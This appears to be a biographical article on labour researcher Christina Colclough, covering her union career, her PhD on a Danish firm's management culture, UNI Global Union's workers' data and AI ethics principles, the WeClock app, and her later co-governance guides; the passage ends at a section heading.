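# Christina Colclough: from Nordic labour research and UNI Global Union to The Why Not Lab

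## Education, labour research and Nordic union posts, to 2013

Christina Jayne Colclough is a British-Danish labour researcher and former trade union official who advises unions and governments on digital technology at work. According to her biography on the OECD's AI policy site, *Christina Colclough*, she wrote the union movement's first principles on workers' data rights and the ethics of AI. She matters to debates on AI at work because she has a background in labour research and union office, and treats the software that schedules, monitors and assesses staff as a matter for bargaining between unions and employers.

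The dates to 2013 below come from *Christina Jayne Colclough*, a profile by the University of Copenhagen's Employment Relations Research Centre (FAOS). The two UNI posts come from a newer FAOS profile with the same title, which gives no dates for them.

- 2001–2007: researcher at FAOS, Copenhagen
- 2008–2013: general secretary of the Nordic Financial Unions (NFU), Stockholm
- May–October 2013: general secretary of the Council of Nordic Trade Unions (NFS), Stockholm
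- After NFS: head of EU affairs at UNI Europa, then lead on future-of-work policy at UNI Global Union
- Since 2020: founder of The Why Not Lab, a consultancy

### Studies and first research

Colclough moved from England to Denmark at eleven. Her student years are known from her own account in a 2013 interview with Nordic Labour Journal, *Christina Colclough is fascinated by the Nordic cooperation model*. After school she spent several years travelling and working abroad, then came to the University of Copenhagen wanting to know why wealth is so unequally divided. She chose cultural geography and grew interested in Europe. A year at Lancaster University in England led to a master's in political economy.

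Before starting a PhD, she coordinated research on two projects at FAOS, which studies relations between employers, employees and their organisations. Her publications from those years include a 2004 conference paper, with E. Michielsens, on whether women fit into the future IT labour market, and a 2005 article on talks between unions and employers in European telecommunications. She also wrote a 2005 paper on why capitalisms and corporate strategies differ, a question close to the one her thesis began with. She was halfway through the thesis in 2007 when someone encouraged her to apply for the top job at NFU. She got it, moved to Stockholm and put the thesis aside. She told the Nordic Labour Journal that she enjoyed being free of "the researcher's objectivity".

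### Collective agreements, the Nordic model and NFU

A collective agreement is a contract on pay and conditions that a union negotiates with an employer or an employers' association. In Norway's 2013 pay round, for example, talks between the union confederation Landsorganisasjonen i Norge and the main employers' association, NHO, broke down on 21 March and went to mediation. Both sides accepted a proposal dated 8 April, according to the confederation's *Beretning 2013* (2014). Everyone under the agreements got 0.75 kroner more an hour, plus a further 1.40 kroner where average pay was below 90 per cent of the average for industrial workers.

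Agreements of this kind are the core of the Nordic labour market model, in which unions and employers settle most terms of employment themselves rather than through legislation. Magnus Gissler, who later headed NFS, says in Nordic Labour Journal's *Magnus Gissler* that there are five national models with a common starting point. Kjellberg (2021) sees the combination of two levels as the distinguishing feature. Central and industry-wide agreements prevent patchy coverage, and strong union clubs give members a presence in the workplace. He argues that either level on its own weakens unions, and he names the Netherlands as too centralised and Britain and Estonia as too decentralised.

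The model also depends on employers being willing to sign agreements. When Tesla refused to negotiate one in Sweden, the metalworkers' union IF Metall went on strike, and unions in Norway, Denmark and Finland took action in support, as the Austrian trade union federation ÖGB reported. Day-to-day relations are usually calmer. In its recruiting brochure *Stronger together* (2026), the Norwegian finance union Finansforbundet offers new members a workplace where unions and management "combine forces".

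NFU brings together finance unions from the five Nordic countries. FAOS put its membership in banking, finance and insurance at about 160,000 in Colclough's time; NFU more recently gave a figure of 150,000, in seven unions. Much of its work is lobbying in Brussels on financial regulation. Gissler, who spent three years at NFU, recalled a period when banks were turning from national into Nordic companies. NFU had been a place for unions to swap experiences, and it became one where they sorted out concrete problems with employers during mergers and acquisitions.

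NFU is a regional body. A global union federation is a similar but larger international body whose members are national trade unions from one group of industries. UNI Global Union, where Colclough later worked, is the federation for service and skills workers.

### The thesis: how a Danish company took its manners abroad

Colclough returned to her PhD in 2012 and finished it that year. She started from the puzzle that Denmark's economy had ranked among the world's most competitive for years despite high wages, high taxes and a labour market full of negotiated rules, all of which many people regard as threats to competitiveness. In *Social kapital under opbygning* (Colclough, 2012), a Danish summary of the thesis, she asked whether the system of agreements might itself help companies to learn. She hypothesised that multinationals that developed in Denmark have personnel policies and practices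 that derive from the Danish model, and that these encourage learning wherever the company operates.

She interviewed 60 managers and employees at the Danish, Polish and Russian subsidiaries of one industrial manufacturer, which she calls IndCo. She interviewed managers individually, in Danish or English, and employees through an independent interpreter. The employees spoke in groups of three to five, partly because they were not used to interviews and partly because an argument within the group might bring out more. Some were still wary. According to *Building Social Capital*, FAOS's report on the public defence of 7 December 2012, she said there that employees had asked her whether she was a spy for management.

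Colclough first compared IndCo's formal policies on training, recruitment, retention and pay, and how it organised work. The differences were large for production workers.

| | Denmark | Poland | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Right to 14 days a year; output targets reduced to match | Internal only, chosen by management; targets unchanged | None |
| Teams | Plan their own work | Under middle managers | Under middle managers |
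| Contracts | Permanent | More fixed-term | Permanent |
| Shop stewards (elected union representatives) | Yes | None | None |

Several Polish workers said they did not ask for training because they would have to make up the lost output. Colclough writes that if she had stopped there, she would have had to conclude that only a limited part of Danish policy had been transferred.

Colclough changed her mind after a group of Polish workers argued about whether IndCo was any different from other firms in the area. One of them, who had been there a long time, banged on the table and said that things at IndCo were the way they ought to be. Colclough then began asking what managers actually did, as opposed to what company policies required. Workers told her that top managers stood in the same canteen queue as everyone else and walked round and chatted, and that one of them baked cakes for the staff.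 Nobody searched workers on the way in or out. Workers could earn a bonus for a good idea that the company could use, bosses ignored small unofficial breaks, and anyone could knock on the manager's door. The workers said all this was far from normal in their countries.

The top-level managers, all Danes, hesitated when she asked whether their style differed from local bosses', and at first said no. They saw that they were breaking local custom only when she put the workers' examples to them. This is the basis for her best-known finding, that Danish managers exported a cooperative style without meaning to.

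She then interpreted the material in terms of social capital, the trust and cooperation among people in an organisation that help them learn and get things done. She divided it into three parts. Structural capital is the network that connects people, who cannot pass on what they know if they never meet. Relational capital is chiefly trust, without which people keep their ideas to themselves even when they do meet. Cognitive capital is the shared norms and goals that give an idea roughly the same meaning for the person who hears it as for the person who had it.

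IndCo Denmark scored high on all three, followed by Poland and then Russia. Teams and informal networks existed everywhere, so the differences were in trust and shared norms. Local middle managers in Poland and Russia found the Danish style hardest to accept. When Colclough asked them whether it was good or bad, most shrugged and turned down the corners of their mouths. In Russia, a local manager was about to replace the Danish head, and employees feared that the cooperative culture would leave with him, which suggests they still saw it more as the boss's personal trait than as the way the company worked.

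Longer-serving workers helped spread the culture. They could run several production lines, so managers moved them between teams, and they took IndCo's norms with them. In *Building Social Capital*, Colclough calls these workers, along with shop stewards and managers, "team-spanners". The thesis ends with a model for use in other organisations. In this model, work organisation and management style directly determine the level of social capital, while labour market regulation, the owners' strategy and outside ideas, for example from consultants, influence management style.

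### What one company can show

Interviews in a single firm were well suited to Colclough's findings. Earlier researchers had mostly talked to managers or read policies, sometimes because companies denied them access to workers. On that evidence, IndCo would have looked like a firm that simply adapted to local habits. Her interviews are also enough to show that a cooperative style can win over workers in places where bosses normally give orders.

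The word "unintentionally" needs some care, because IndCo exported its culture deliberately. It had a policy of putting people in charge who understood its "spirit and culture", and headquarters had vetted one top manager, an outsider, before accepting him. The heads of the Polish and Russian subsidiaries both said they had dismissed managers who could not get used to the new norms. But the company had not planned the effect on learning that Colclough attributes to its culture. No one she interviewed mentioned learning or social capital, and individual managers may well have been unaware of how odd they looked.

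That effect is the weakest part of the argument. Colclough acknowledges that she took the connection between social capital and learning from earlier research, and that IndCo's potential for learning is rising provided that the connection is valid. In the thesis abstract, the company is "potentially" improving its learning abilities. The condition is missing from the university's later publicity for the work. In FAOS's *Danish managers maintain an open company culture abroad* (2013), she says her study shows that a company's potential for innovation increases when people have good opportunities to share knowledge, and she warns firms that a diluted version of the open style could damage innovation in the longer term. The warning is plausible, but testing it would require a measure of innovation and a comparison with companies that managed their people differently.

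One case also cannot establish that the Danish model was the cause. IndCo's founders had shaped its culture, its owners wanted to keep it, and the Danish workforce was, by the employees' account, fully unionised. These factors were all present in the same firm, so their effects cannot be separated. Colclough also accepts this, writing that the similarities between the model and the company are hard to ignore but do not prove that one produced the other. Her examiners raised the same problems, asking what a Danish management style consists of, how anyone could measure it, and what followed from her choice of countries. Someone in the audience asked whether another company, in another sector, would have had the same success.

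Other case studies give some reason to doubt that it would. In *Social capital at work*, Mineev and Bourmistrov followed an attempt to adapt a Norwegian cooperation model to industry in the Russian North. Cooperation developed there, but in a form far from the Norwegian one, with personal ties mixed with organisational ones and political aims with business ones. One of Colclough's examiners, Dana Minbaeva of Copenhagen Business School, later studied the reverse situation, a foreign owner in a Danish company, with Steen Navrbjerg of FAOS. *The (un)predictable factor* draws on 16 years of material from the company and describes how the owner upset its relations and norms and put its existing social capital at risk. FAOS (2016) added that employees under more liberal labour market models would probably react quite differently, and that comparative studies were needed.

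### "Us" at the Council of Nordic Trade Unions

Colclough took over at NFS in May 2013. The council, founded in 1972, coordinates the policies of national confederations of unions. At the time it had 16 member confederations, with nearly nine million members between them. Her predecessor, Loa Brynjulfsdottir, had made it her priority to defend collective agreements against the EU's preference for regulation, as she explained in Nordic Labour Journal's *Loa Brynjulfsdottir wants to defend the collective agreement model*. Nordic employers have no joint organisation to match the council, so one of the model's three pillars (employers, unions and governments) is missing at Nordic level, according to Nordic Labour Journal's *Nordic trade unions “too distant from rest of EU”*.

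Colclough told the Nordic Labour Journal that she would start by visiting the member organisations to hear what they wanted. She already thought NFS might be trying to do too much. She asked what it was *not* doing, and suggested that it become known for expertise on a few subjects, above all the Nordic model.

She based her case for that model on how union representatives refer to the company they work for. Nordic representatives say "us", she said, while representatives elsewhere mostly say "it" or "they". She took this as a sign of a culture of cooperation in which even a new or unskilled employee dares to suggest improvements, and she believed that innovation depended on that culture. The Nordic Labour Journal wrote that her PhD gave the claim scientific backing, which is only partly right. The employees she interviewed at IndCo Denmark did all say "we" about the company. In her Danish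 summary she also says that shop stewards in England and France consistently say "they", but she cites no study for this. Her own fieldwork could not have tested the contrast, because the Polish and Russian subsidiaries had no shop stewards.

She still worried about the "us", particularly in profitable firms. After the economic downturn, she said, many companies were getting rid of large numbers of employees even though they were doing well financially. This made people insecure, and she thought insecurity would wear away the cooperation that had made the companies competitive. The "us" could evidently survive redundancies that people believed were necessary, since one of the phrases she quotes from Danish shop stewards is "we have to cut back so that we can stay in Denmark".

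This worry was unfashionable in one respect, because The Economist declared the Nordic countries the world's next "supermodel" that same year. *Trade unions in the Nordic labor market models* attributes that verdict to the way these countries put market dynamics and income security ahead of keeping people in the same job. Colclough admired the welfare state behind that income security. But if trust builds up among people who work together for years, as it did in IndCo's teams, easy dismissals do harm that unemployment benefit does not make up for.

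Colclough left NFS in October 2013, about six months after she started, so she had little time to act on any of this. FAOS gives the dates but no reason, and the Nordic Labour Journal's later profile of Gissler, who took over in February 2014, does not mention Colclough's departure. She then became head of EU affairs at UNI Europa.

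## Work at UNI Global Union: data rights, AI principles and the WeClock app

UNI Europa, which Colclough joined after NFS, is UNI Global Union's European organisation. According to Eurofound's *UNI Europa*, it is based in Brussels, represents workers in sectors including banking, postal services, cleaning and hairdressing, and holds sector-level talks with employers' bodies. As head of EU affairs, Colclough did work similar to what she had done at NFU, before moving to UNI Global Union itself.

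The date of that move is unclear, but she was a director at UNI Global Union by May 2019, when it quoted her in a press release on the OECD's new AI principles. Her title was director of platform and agency workers, digitalisation and trade, which the World Economic Forum's profile, *Christina Colclough*, also lists.

Platform workers, such as couriers, get their jobs through an app or website, while agency workers have a contract with a temp agency that hires them out. The surviving documents deal more with platform workers than with agency workers. In the 2019 release, UNI called for transparency about the algorithms that set prices, and therefore wages, on online platforms. It had earlier demanded that workers be able to take their ratings from one platform to another. Most of the rest of Colclough's known work at UNI concerns digitalisation. Trade is the least documented part of her title,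 as none of the UNI texts linked to her deals with it. *Digitalisation*, her later guide for the public-sector federation Public Services International, has a chapter on digital trade and tax.

### Two documents and an ambiguous date

The work her biographies mention most is a pair of documents, one on workers' data and one on AI. UNI's web pages for them, *10 Principles for Workers’ Data Rights and Privacy* (2017) and *10 Principles for Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2017), are both dated "11.02.17", which could mean 11 February or 2 November.

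November is much more likely. The data principles cite an opinion on data processing at work that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in June 2017. They also mention a joint project with the engineering body IEEE, which did not approve it until 23 March. *Principles for AI*, Clarke's (2019) collection of such documents, dates UNI's AI principles to December 2017, so they may have been published a little after the date on UNI's page.

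FAOS and her OECD biography, *Christina Colclough*, credit Colclough with the union movement's first statement on both workers' data rights and AI ethics. But UNI Global Union's *Top 10 Principles for Workers’ Data Privacy and Protection* credits only UNI, and the Spanish edition of its AI principles, *Principales 10 principios relativos a la Inteligencia Artificial Ética*, also names no individual. Colclough may well have written both documents, since she led UNI's work in this field and unions usually publish policy in their own name.

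### What UNI wanted for workers' data

Workers' data rights are the rights of workers and their unions to see, influence, correct and delete the data that employers collect about workers on the job. UNI argued that employers were using such data to decide whom to hire, promote, caution or dismiss, while the law did not specifically cover data from monitoring. UNI also warned that managers would gain a lasting advantage if they alone had the information.

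Under the first principle, workers can ask at reasonable intervals what personal data their employer is processing and where it came from, and can have it corrected, blocked or erased. Their representatives can also see personal data, but only what they need to represent people or to check that the employer is keeping an agreement.

The same principle rules out consent as the legal basis for processing data at work, because an employee who depends on the employer for a wage is rarely free to say no. If a signature were enough, an employer could include a consent form with the employment contract, so UNI wanted employers to justify the collection itself.

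Data minimisation means that employers may collect only the data they need for a particular aim. UNI's version also limits who may use the data and for how long. Before introducing a monitoring system, an employer must tell workers what it is for and how long it will keep the records. If the technology is high-risk, the employer must also assess its effect on privacy. If workers suspect a threat to their privacy or dignity, they can call for a veto, which lasts until the employer has shown in writing that there is no such threat and the workers have agreed.

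The right to explanation applies to important decisions about people. For instance, a rejected job applicant could find out what the company based its decision on, including any data it got from outside sources. UNI was particularly worried about discrimination based on predictions about someone's health.

Employers may use biometric data, such as fingerprints and iris scans, when no less intrusive method is available and safeguards are in place, although the heading above this rule reads that such data "must be exempt". They may also use location tracking where necessary for a legitimate purpose, such as protecting health and safety, but monitoring can only be a side effect of that purpose and must not be continuous. A delivery firm could presumably track its vans to protect the cargo, though it would then be hard to stop a manager from using the same map to check how long drivers take for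 lunch.

To address such problems, UNI proposed a workplace data governance body that would include shop stewards and whose members would all receive training. Colclough later developed this idea under the name co-governance. The tenth principle is to enforce the other nine through collective agreements with a company or a whole sector. Where there is no collective bargaining, employers should set up the governance body themselves.

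This is the weak point of the scheme, because an employer that refuses to sign a collective agreement, as Tesla did in Sweden, has little reason to create a body that would restrain it. UNI acknowledged in the AI document that only a few company agreements anywhere gave workers rights over decisions that managers base on AI. Its European organisation has since helped build a database of clauses on AI and algorithmic management (the use of software and data to schedule, monitor, assess, hire or dismiss workers). OECD Global Deal's *Responsible adoption of artificial intelligence through collective bargaining agreements* recommends the database to negotiators as a source of examples.

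The project with IEEE, which took more than four years, offered a second route, a technical standard that employers anywhere could adopt. A working group led by Ulf Bengtsson developed the standard, and IEEE (2021) published it on 19 November 2021, after Colclough had left UNI. It sets out methods for collecting, storing, sharing and destroying employee data, with criteria for judging whether an employer conforms. Certification is outside its scope, according to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparent Employer Data Governance* (2021), so the standard itself gives workers no way to get an employer's claims certified.

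### The gap in the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, took effect in May 2018. It gave individuals rights that resemble several of UNI's demands, including access to their data and correction of errors. In *redefining work*, a 2019 article for its Young Workers' Lab, UNI Global Union welcomed the law but complained that it did not make companies transparent and accountable to workers as a group.

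Suppose scheduling software gives worse shifts to employees who have taken sick leave. One employee can ask for her own records, but they will not show how the software treats everyone else. The union could find the pattern if it had the whole workforce's data, but the GDPR gives it no general right to that data. UNI described the result as an information asymmetry that weakened unions in bargaining.

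The criticism is fair, though the GDPR leaves room for a remedy. Article 88 allows member states to adopt more specific rules on employees' data, by law or by collective agreement. These rules can include collective rights, but Article 88 does not require them, so workers depend on their government or on the strength of their union. The EU later went further for platform workers in the Platform Work Directive of 2024, which member states had to put into national law by 2026. EFF, an American digital rights organisation, called the directive's protections far-reaching but warned that workers can seldom challenge their employers alone and need unions to help enforce such rights.

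### The ten principles for AI

UNI wrote the second document for unions and shop stewards to use in negotiations, and also to persuade designers and managers to involve workers. These are its ten principles, in shortened form:

1. Make AI systems transparent, so that people can find out how and why a system reached a decision.
2. Equip them with an "ethical black box" that records what they did and the ethical considerations built into them.
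3. Make AI serve people and planet.
4. Keep humans in command.
5. Ensure that AI is genderless and unbiased.
6. Share the benefits of AI.
7. Secure a just transition for workers whom AI displaces, and support fundamental rights and freedoms.
8. Set up global and regional governance bodies that include unions.
9. Ban the attribution of responsibility to robots.
10. Ban an AI arms race.

Human command means that machines keep the legal status of tools, and that "legal persons", which include companies as well as people, control and are responsible for them at all times. Under the same heading, UNI demanded a right to an explanation when an employer uses AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal. The transparency principle adds a right to appeal against an automated decision and have a human review it.

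The ban on making robots responsible follows from this. UNI took it from principles of robotics that Joanna Bryson and other researchers drew up in 2011 for Britain's engineering research council. Under those principles, a person is always legally responsible for a robot, so a company could not answer a worker's complaint about unfair dismissal by blaming the software.

The arms-race principle is a single sentence calling for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, in which UNI includes cyber warfare. It fits badly with the other principles because UNI told unions to write all ten into collective agreements and agreements with multinationals, and a shop steward cannot negotiate a weapons ban. For matters on this scale, UNI wanted a global convention on ethical AI, which it called "the most viable guarantee for human survival", but it gave no argument for so large a claim. The governance bodies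 in its eighth principle would have been modest by comparison, able only to recommend ways of complying.

In a more original proposal, UNI suggested that every AI system might contain an "8798" algorithm to check it against the core conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO), and that a system which failed the check should shut down. The number evidently comes from Conventions 87 and 98, on freedom of association and collective bargaining. UNI did not explain how a program would detect, for example, that a company was discouraging people from joining a union, which even courts often find difficult to determine.

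Other parts clearly draw on earlier work. The sixth principle opens with "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible", which appears word for word in the Asilomar AI Principles, published by the Future of Life Institute in January 2017. UNI changed the next sentence to say that prosperity should be spread "equally" as well as broadly. It listed a news article about the Asilomar principles among its sources. UNI's principles could still be the union movement's first, as claimed, even though UNI borrowed a good deal. It mainly contributed the workers' side, including consultation, appeal, retraining and a place for unions in governance.

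Clarke scored documents of this kind against his own list of 50 principles for responsible AI. UNI's document covered 11, as did Asilomar's, while Google's and IBM's covered seven each. He also observed that none of the documents he had collected was binding. UNI's plan to put its principles into collective agreements was at least an attempt to address this, and most of the others included no such attempt.

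UNI also worked with the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD on the OECD's AI principles of May 2019. Under these principles, governments should ensure a fair transition for workers, including through talks between unions and employers. Colclough said she was proud to have been part of the work and that unions should use the text to hold governments to account. The fair-transition clause resembles UNI's seventh principle, although the press release does not show who proposed the clause.

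### The Young Workers' Lab

Demanding access to employers' data was slow, so UNI also looked for ways workers could collect their own. FAOS describes the Young Workers' Lab, which Colclough led, as participatory action research, in which the people studied help run the project. The lab's guiding question was how unions and young workers could use digital technology to improve young people's jobs and give them more say. That question inspired a 2019 review of digital tools for unions. The Berkman Klein Center's *Connective Action* announced the review because Jonnie Penn, an affiliate of the Harvard centre, had co-edited it.

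In *redefining work*, UNI asked what counted as work. A homecare worker drives between clients, a courier waits for the next order, and an office worker reads emails in the evening. Unions that wanted to show how much of this time went unpaid had only anecdotes. UNI proposed an app that would be "like a fitness tracker for the workday", and explained it with an imaginary company whose staff were increasingly stressed and burning out.

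In this example, the union and its members first decide together to spend three weeks measuring whether people get their breaks during working hours and whether they sleep properly or wake in the night to check email. Members who want to take part download the app and consent. Their phones then record when they are moving or still, and when they are on or off.

Each worker alone owns their data. At the end, they look at it and choose whether to share it with the union in anonymised form, keep it or delete it. UNI expected members to compare results and start talking, perhaps drawing in colleagues who had not joined the union. The union would then have to act on the findings by negotiating with management or campaigning in public.

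The lab's technical advisers did much to shape the app's design. They had warned UNI against subjecting members to more mass surveillance, and asked for a method that relied on explicit consent, measured one concrete problem and stopped after a fixed time. The app is therefore based on consent, though UNI had rejected consent as a justification for data collection by employers. The difference is that members can refuse the union without risking their jobs, although too much pressure from colleagues and organisers could make it hard to refuse.

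UNI was too confident in promising "indisputable evidence" from workers' phones. A phone lying still in a locker looks the same in the records as one carried by a worker who is resting, and a phone that comes on at three in the morning may belong to someone watching a film. An employer would raise these objections. Members who volunteer for a study of stress may also be more stressed than their colleagues. The records could still support a case if many of them showed the same pattern and the workers explained it in their own words.

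### WeClock in use

The app became WeClock. The Guardian Project, a nonprofit developer of privacy software, built it with UNI unions and others, and they released a beta version in 2020, during the pandemic. The British union Prospect had helped to test earlier versions. In Bectu's *Workers taking control of our own data*, Prospect's research director, Andrew Pakes, wrote that the union was impressed with what WeClock could do, but he gave no findings from the test. He called Colclough "one of the leads on the app", whereas FAOS says that her team developed it.

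Dan Calacci, a doctoral student at the MIT Media Lab who helped create WeClock, told Internet Health Report (2022) that there had been a few pilots with American unions, and that union leaders in the Global South were collecting workers' locations and hours to look for wage theft. The developers had added a button for marking the start and end of a shift, and an Apple Watch version for people who could not take a phone into work. Calacci did not report any results from the pilots, and acknowledged that workers and organisers found the data hard to analyse. Calacci thought the data gave workers power only when many of them pooled it.

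The most detailed evidence comes from New York State. Ming, Tolera and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data-Driven Advocacy in Home Healthcare Work*, adapted WeClock for home care workers, adding questions about unpaid tasks and a way to upload payslips. Fourteen workers used it, and 11 gave feedback afterwards. The main trial lasted four to eight weeks. The workers wrote 138 journal entries, reporting that they had paid for a bus or taxi 36 times and arrived early or left late 19 times. In 113 entries, they said they were satisfied with their work.

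The trial uncovered small problems with pay. For one worker, Ming and colleagues found discrepancies of about 30 minutes between the hours they had tracked, her employer's records and her payslip. Another noticed that she had not received overtime pay for a holiday, but she found this while uploading her payslips, not through the phone's sensors. The location data were often imprecise. One woman's recorded shifts consistently started late and were too short, possibly because of a poor internet connection. Such an error would help an employer who was underpaying her.

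WeClock stores data on the phone so that workers can decide what to share, but one participant assumed it was sending everything automatically and got in touch to ask whether it was working. When the researchers added automatic uploading, all the workers chose it, probably because they trusted the advocacy group involved. The workers worried more about their clients' privacy than their own, and one switched off location tracking because it might reveal a client's address.

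Organisers mostly said that the data confirmed what they already knew. One feared that workers who had recorded a grievance would feel they had done their part, when the organiser wanted them to picket or strike. Another pointed out that the larger agencies had nearly 3,000 workers, so persuading policymakers would take data from hundreds of people. Getting that many would be difficult, since the researchers had paid participants $10 for each week of data and still had to send reminders.

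WeClock is still available, but it is a small project. Android Stats' *WeClock* lists 1,581 Android users and a last update on 13 May 2024, which still had a test release's version number. Apple's *WeClock* listing offered the iPhone version for free in 2026. Neither source shows how many people used the app in a union campaign, and there is no published case of a union using its data to obtain back pay or a new contract clause.

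## The Why Not Lab since 2020: joint control of workplace algorithms

The Why Not Lab is Colclough's own consultancy on digital technology at work. The founding date of 2020 is consistent with UNI still quoting her as a director in May 2019 and the speaker list for a 2021 OECD event naming her as the Lab's founder. In *Keeping Work Human with Dr. Christina Colclough*, a Pondering AI podcast interview from after the release of ChatGPT, she said she left the union movement because the technology was suddenly growing exponentially and she wanted to dig deeper into it and support those who wanted a more critical view.

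The Lab works exclusively for progressive organisations, trade unions, public services and governments, according to *Christina Colclough*, her author profile at the online magazine Social Europe. It offers them training, speeches, reports and advice on strategy. It seems to be small, since *The Why Not Lab*, by Public Services International (PSI), the global federation of public service unions, describes it as run by Colclough, who works with outside experts and partners. She evidently spends much of her time speaking. *Founder, The Why Not Lab*, her biography for the American performers' union SAG-AFTRA, reports over 400 speeches and training sessions in three years, more than two a week.

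### The four stages of workplace data

Colclough set out the idea behind most of this work in *Workers' rights* (Colclough, 2020), which Social Europe published on 3 September. During the pandemic, employers who wanted people back at work were introducing apps and wearable devices, which many workers had to accept or risk losing their jobs. She wanted unions to negotiate rights over workers' data for as long as the data exist, and to win a say in governing the systems that use that data.

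She divides the life of the data into four stages. The first is collection, when workers should know which tools the employer plans to use and where the data come from, and should be able to object to or reject a tool. The second is analysis, when software draws inferences (conclusions or predictions about a person, such as how likely she is to resign). Workers should be able to see these inferences and to correct, block or delete them.

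At the storage stage, Colclough was mainly concerned with where the data end up. Governments were negotiating over e-commerce at the World Trade Organization, and she feared that a deal on the "free flow of data" would let companies move records to wherever privacy law was weakest. The last stage, off-boarding, covers deleting data and passing them on. She wanted unions to know what the employer is selling or transferring and to whom, and to be able to block it. At a minimum, they should be able to have data and inferences deleted once these have served their original purpose.

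Much of this was already in UNI's 2017 principles. The biggest change is the weight Colclough puts on inferences, which employers can use to set schedules and pay or to decide whom to hire, promote and dismiss. A right to correct one's records is little help, because accurate records can produce a bad inference. A nurse who took three weeks off for an operation may be healthy now, but software could still use her accurate records to score her as likely to be absent. She can challenge that score only if she knows it exists.

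Colclough's account of the law is not quite consistent. She calls the lack of rights over inferences a gap in regulation, but she also notes that inferences that can be used to identify a person are personal data under the GDPR, so GDPR rights apply to them. For workers in the EU, the problem may therefore be less a lack of rights than difficulty in using them.

### What a union could do about a scheduling app

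In 2025, Colclough, PSI and the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (FES), a German political foundation, turned the article's scheme into a short guide for unions, *The Data Lifecycle at Work*. The guide makes access a separate stage and merges storage with off-boarding. It includes an exercise in which an employer orders workers to install an app on their private phones and use it to change shifts, book holidays and report sickness. The app also tracks their location and clocks them in or out when they come within five metres of the entrance. Its designers are in Europe, but the data are stored on an Amazon server in India.

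On data collection, the guide suggests demanding that management not make anyone install the app on a private phone, because such apps can gather more than the employer admits. With a work phone, people could at least leave the tracker at work.

Access means who can see that someone has asked to change a shift. Someone who makes many requests may be ill or have trouble at home, and colleagues could work this out if everyone can see the requests. The union could insist that only the manager who approves shifts sees these requests.

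According to the guide, the problem at the analysis stage is that the app's automatic clock would not count some work as working time, such as when hospital staff help patients to their cars or teachers supervise children in the playground. A union could demand that workers confirm their own hours instead.

If the employer later used the same records to predict who will call in sick, and planned shifts accordingly, the union would need to see the predictions as well as the records. The guide recommends limiting the use of data to the purpose management stated when collecting it. Under such a clause, an employer that introduced the app to record sickness could not use it to forecast sickness.

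The demands for storage are that the data stay in the country where people work and that the employer not sell the data. The union could also set a date for deletion, since the employer has little reason to keep a record of a worker's movements after paying her for the shift.

An employer can refuse all of this if the union is weak. In the Social Europe article, Colclough answers that unions in Europe already have some legal tools. Employers must assess the effect on privacy before they introduce high-risk technology, and she writes that they must also consult workers. Her claim about consultation is too strong. In *What do data rights do for workers?*, Dencik, Brand and Murphy (2024) cite the legal scholar Halefom Abraha's warning that employers themselves decide when consultation is appropriate.

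Her other, more practical suggestion is that a union could organise hundreds of workers to request their personal data at once, since each has a right to her own. This would get round the GDPR's lack of a collective right, but Colclough says the union would need lawyers and data analysts to make use of the replies. Employers would also have to answer properly. FES's *Worker data rights under the GDPR and beyond*, which includes work by experts from ten EU countries, reports that authorities widely underenforce data rights at work.

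### Co-governance

Co-governance is Colclough's term for management and workers' representatives jointly overseeing digital systems at work. Shop stewards help assess a system before the employer introduces it, and again once it is running. The two sides ask whether it serves its purpose, whether it is biased, what they can do about any bias and which trade-offs they will accept. They log the effects they predicted and those they found.

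Her main argument is that no employer can assess fairness alone, because what is fair to the employer may not be fair to the workers. For example, a rota that minimises overtime can look fair to a manager and still give the same few people every late shift. She adds that managers often know little about the systems they have bought.

Colclough considers the later assessments especially important. The EU was planning to certify AI systems before they could enter its market, and in the Pondering AI interview she asked how anyone could certify something that keeps changing, unless regulators also required regular checks afterwards. She also objected that industry dominates the bodies that write technical standards, and wondered whether governments were privatising regulation. Her view of standards was much less hopeful than UNI's in 2017, when UNI was working on a standard with IEEE.

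The *Co-governance Guide* (2025), by the same three partners as the data guide, turns the idea into 27 questions for management. The first, simple questions are about which systems management uses that affect workers, and who designed and owns them. Later questions cover who is responsible for each system, how workers can challenge a decision, and what the supplier must do if the system causes harm. One is about sharing the gains, for instance through shorter hours or higher wages. If a manager cannot answer a question, the two sides agree on a deadline.

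Unions can then rewrite the questions as clauses for a collective agreement. For example, the question about designers and owners becomes a requirement that management tell all workers, before introducing a technology, which developers and suppliers have access to their personal data. The guide's greatest strength is probably that its questions require no technical knowledge. A shop steward who cannot code can use them to find out in one meeting whether anyone in the company understands the scheduling software.

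Other unions use the term too. The TUC, Britain's trade union confederation, described consultation and collective bargaining as a system of co-governance in *People Powered Technology* (2022). It is unclear whether the TUC took the word from Colclough, but it commissioned a report from her Lab soon afterwards.

### Public services and shared control of data

Colclough wrote *Digitalisation*, her longest guide for PSI, during the pandemic. It covers subjects including tax, smart cities and health care, and each chapter ends with suggestions for unions. The first chapter discusses governments that use private companies' software to help decide on benefits, policing and exam grades. Profiles partly take the place of meetings with a caseworker, and problems that the welfare state used to treat as shared become the individual's "risk".

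As a remedy, Colclough proposes collective data rights, which would let a group decide together about data that concerns all its members. People might pool their data in a collective or place it in a data trust, whose trustees manage it on the members' behalf. She regards stronger rights for workers as a prerequisite for any of this.

Her proposal for public contracts is easier to put into practice. Under it, a public body and the company it hires would jointly control and assess the data that the work generates. For example, a town might pay a firm to run its home care visits. If only the firm can analyse the records of who needed help and how long each visit took, the town will find it harder every year to judge the service and will struggle to take it back into public hands, an option Colclough wants to protect.

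She returned to this in *Digitisation in the public sector*, a report the TUC commissioned. She drew on interviews from late 2022 with British unions and workplace representatives, many of whom described software that did not work. Staff filed cases both on paper and on screen because the system might lose something. In the courts, legal advisers were entering data when they should have been advising magistrates. One interviewee said the system changed what people had typed and wrongly flagged people as suicidal.

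Colclough recommended that public bodies gain a contractual right to demand changes to a faulty system. She also wanted supplier contracts to be public, after interviewees told her that the authorities had refused a freedom of information request about developers on grounds of commercial sensitivity.

Clauses on digital technology are becoming more common, or at least easier to find. PSI launched a public database, the Digital Bargaining Hub, in April 2023 with around 140 clauses, and OECD Global Deal later counted more than 500. PSI's training material for negotiators covers the hub, a data rights tool and the co-governance guide. The count does not measure how many employers keep to the clauses or how many unions used Colclough's material to win them.

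### Using Europe's €2 trillion

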